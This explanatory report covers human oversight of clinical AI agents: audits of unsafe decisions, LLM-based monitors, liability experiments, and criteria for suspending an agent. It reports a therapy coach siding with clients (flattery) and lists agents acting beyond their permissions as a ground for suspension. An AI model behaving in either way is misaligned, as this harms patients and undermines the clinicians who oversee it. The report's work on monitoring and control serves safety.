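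Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, audited AI systems on 300 past or written cases, most of them in cardiology. They replayed each case as a series of checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the system received only the evidence available by then, without the clinicians' conclusions, and recommended tests, treatments and where the patient should go next.

A language model then scored each part of every decision for clinical validity, from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (acceptable), and for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Each decision received the highest harm score among its parts and any important omissions, and a score of 2 or more made it potentially unsafe. The model had access to the patient's final diagnosis but was instructed not to penalise a system for missing that diagnosis before the evidence supported it.

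To calibrate the judge, the researchers sampled 300 complete sequences of decisions, drawing extra sequences from the groups that the judge had marked as dangerous. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds scored each decision independently, and the researchers used the median score. When the scores were far apart, a senior physician decided. The researchers weighted the results so that a sequence with a one-in-five chance of selection counted as five.

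Calibration made a large difference. The judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, about twice the clinicians' figure of 23.5%, so a hospital that relied on the judge alone would have thought its agent much less safe than clinicians did. But clinicians aren't a firm standard either. When ten of them rated the same 50 errors for harm, their agreement was only 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

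Of the sequences from the Chinese teaching hospital that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one potentially unsafe decision (95% confidence interval 42.9% to 66.9%). The figure was 76.2% for admissions to a US hospital and 39.6% for the written cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest general model tested, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those included a potentially unsafe decision. The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action.

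These figures describe what could have happened if someone had followed the advice, not harm that patients suffered. The replay also disadvantages the systems, because they received no result when they requested a test the hospital had never done.

In the second part of the study, the researchers tested oversight on 150 errors. They froze each case at the first mistake and compared what the system did next after different kinds of feedback. A bare instruction to reconsider resolved 24.8% of the errors, while a correction that explained the problem, the right action and the reason for it resolved 73.6%. The format of the feedback made hardly any difference.

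Full corrections were the better choice overall, since 56.0% of them led to an acceptable next decision with no potentially unsafe element, compared with 15.0% of bare rejections. However, a new and unrelated potentially unsafe decision followed within two checkpoints in 30.2% of cases after a full correction, compared with 19.7% after a bare rejection. One possible reason is that the system kept relying on the correction after new evidence had made it outdated.

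A reject button is a weak form of oversight if the agent stays involved in the patient's care. Giving a reason for the rejection, such as "weight today 71 kg", is more useful, provided the software passes it back to the agent. When auditors sample an override, they should also look at the agent's next two decisions for that patient.

### Choosing cases for clinicians to examine

A service that produces hundreds of thousands of outputs has to choose which ones clinicians read. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how Grow Therapy, a US company, oversaw 352,649 conversations between therapy clients and an AI coach over about ten months. The coach helps clients practise skills between sessions and isn't supposed to diagnose, prescribe or handle a crisis.

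One language model monitors each conversation for signs of danger. If it detects a serious risk, it pauses the chat, displays crisis contacts and alerts the client's therapist. Another model later scores every conversation for qualities such as safety and empathy.

Psychologists and social workers then read a subset of the conversations, giving priority to those with a safety event and sampling more heavily from those with low scores or unusual length. They also read a random sample of conversations that the software didn't flag, because otherwise nobody would learn what the automated scores miss.

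Clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. The scores therefore help clinicians find problems, but most of the problems may still be in unflagged conversations. Suppose the software flags 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and 20% of those are poor, compared with 5% of the rest. Clinicians who reviewed only the flagged conversations would find 200 poor ones and miss 450. Scult and colleagues don't report the rates needed to make this calculation for the coach.

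The clinicians' findings led to changes in the software. Reviewers noticed that it was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the threshold. They also found that the coach tended to take the client's side in quarrels. The coach was picking up the client's view over many turns, so the company reduced how much of the earlier conversation the model could see. The company says later checks confirmed both improvements but gives no figures.

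The study has no comparison group and doesn't report whether clients did better. Three of its five authors work for the company, one advises it and one collaborates with it on research. Its selection method is still worth copying for an agent that drafts orders, though a paused conversation is much easier to correct than a drug the patient has already taken.

### Who answers for a missed error

If an audit shows that a doctor missed an error, the hospital has to decide what to conclude about the doctor. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *The BMJ* that clinician-in-the-loop review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Clinicians who are already short of time and attention become ultimately responsible for systems whose workings they can't see. Some of these systems, such as risk scores that a hospital builds for itself, are often used without a regulator checking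 them first.

Defenders of clinician sign-off argue that professional accountability protects patients. Medical Protection (2025), which supports doctors and dentists in legal and disciplinary cases, gives the usual reason, that people contribute judgement, context and accountability. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a framework for hospital physicians, states that the physician is ultimately responsible, as with any other decision-support tool, and that an effective human in the loop is the best way to keep patients safe.

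Accountability gives a doctor a strong reason to check, but it can't give the doctor more time or make a missing result visible. Seeded errors can help distinguish carelessness from these problems. If most reviewers miss the same error, the screen, the workload or the agent is a more likely cause than one doctor's carelessness. The hospital has better grounds for looking at the individual if nearly everyone else catches the error.

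The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises a compromise proposed by Price. Price argues that, for now, hospitals and regulators should give clinicians clear, limited oversight roles, with training and continued monitoring. In the longer term, regulators should evaluate AI systems as tools that can work without constant supervision, which would put more of the burden of proof on developers.

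### How jurors and the public assign blame

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that disagreeing with AI can be legally risky. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a case about a brain bleed, nearly three quarters sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed, compared with just over 56% when the case didn't mention AI and half when the AI had also missed it.

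Jurors became more lenient when they were told about the AI's errors. In the case where the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

Whether doctors read a scan before seeing the AI's output also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment in which 282 people read about a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI warning. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, 74.7% sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the warning, compared with 52.9% if the radiologist had read it both before and after. This is another reason to have doctors record their own choice first in full reviews, and to keep the timestamps that prove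 they did so.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) found a similar but milder pattern for drug treatment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They asked American and German adults and German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept AI advice that matched standard care than to reject it. On a seven-point scale, Americans rated accepting it 5.45 and rejecting it 4.74. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, respondents rated accepting and rejecting it similarly.

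*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that people held the hospital more responsible for harm when AI had been involved than when a physician had acted alone, and were more likely to say they would complain or sue. The reaction was weaker when the physician had worked interactively with the AI.

All of these participants judged written cases, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts. In the radiology experiments, the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the doctor. A doctor who correctly overrules bad advice would normally face no injury claim, but can't be sure at the time that the advice is bad. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology studies, argues that this discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients then bear the cost of unnecessary tests.

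Doctors worry about both overriding the software and following it. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study in psychiatry, participants feared legal trouble if their judgment departed from the software's. One participant also expected a psychiatrist who simply trusted the machine to be at fault if the patient died.

### Surveillance and defensive clicking

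Defensive clicking is activity that is meant to protect the clinician in the log but has little value for the patient, such as leaving a draft open to lengthen the recorded review time. If managers count opened sources, a doctor can satisfy them by opening the kidney result without reading it. Doctors may also accept doubtful advice because they fear blame for overriding it, or escalate everything because they fear blame for missing an error.

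Each of these responses makes the review worse while making the record look better. The hospital also loses its best means of detecting the problem, because the measures no longer reflect how people work. Few studies have directly tested whether monitoring EHR logs has this effect, but the legal experiments suggest a plausible motive for doctors to respond this way.

Some warning signs are fairly easy to spot. If the hospital sets a minimum review time of 60 seconds, a cluster of reviews that last 61 or 62 seconds suggests that people are just waiting for the minimum to pass. The same typed reason in dozens of unrelated cases is another warning sign, as is a rise in escalations while the share that reviewers consider necessary falls.

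A hospital can reduce the pressure by reporting review times and override rates for teams rather than individuals. Seeded-error results should go privately to the doctor concerned, with an explanation of the error. The hospital may still need to investigate one person's work after serious harm or a persistent pattern of unsafe decisions, but it should base any judgment on blinded review of the cases rather than click counts. Before it promises staff that audit results are confidential, it should ask its lawyers whether a court could order their release.

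### When to suspend an agent and when to restore it

Oversight should continue until a hospital stops using a system, according to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*. A hospital also needs to know when to pause the system. The conditions below are suggestions, not regulatory rules, and each hospital should set its own limits before launch.

Any clinician in charge of a shift should be able to suspend the agent immediately if:

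- it contributed to a death or serious injury, or nearly did, and the same fault could affect another patient
- it acted on the wrong patient or beyond its permissions
- its actions no longer appear in the audit record
- the vendor changed the model or its instructions without telling the hospital
- nobody with the right training is available to review its work or answer its escalations

The monthly audit may also justify suspension. If the hospital requires a catch rate of at least 70%, a result of 60 in 100 fails because the whole confidence interval, 50% to 69%, is below 70%. An estimated rate of serious uncaught errors above the agreed maximum should also justify suspension, as should clearly worse results for one patient group two months in a row.

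The hospital can limit the suspension to one type of recommendation if the fault is clearly confined to that type. The agent can keep running silently so engineers can study it. Someone must go through the unfinished work, withdraw unsigned drafts, and check any orders the agent has already sent. Clinicians need enough staff and practice to work without the agent.

Restoring the agent should take more than switching it off. A clinical leader and someone independent of the vendor should both agree that it has met these conditions:

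1. Investigators have found the cause and can reproduce the error from the records.
2. The corrected agent handles the original case and similar ones safely. Testers also follow its later decisions, because a repair can introduce new errors.
3. A silent run on current patients shows an acceptable error rate. With no serious errors in 300 random cases, the upper bound is about 1%. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000, or roughly three months of full-review cases in the invented service.
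4. Reviewers have passed a new seeded-error test that includes the fault behind the suspension.
5. The affected type of recommendation returns with full review, whatever its earlier tier, and moves down only after new evidence from the hospital's own patients.

If investigators can't find the cause, the agent should stay off for that type of recommendation, even if the error hasn't happened again.
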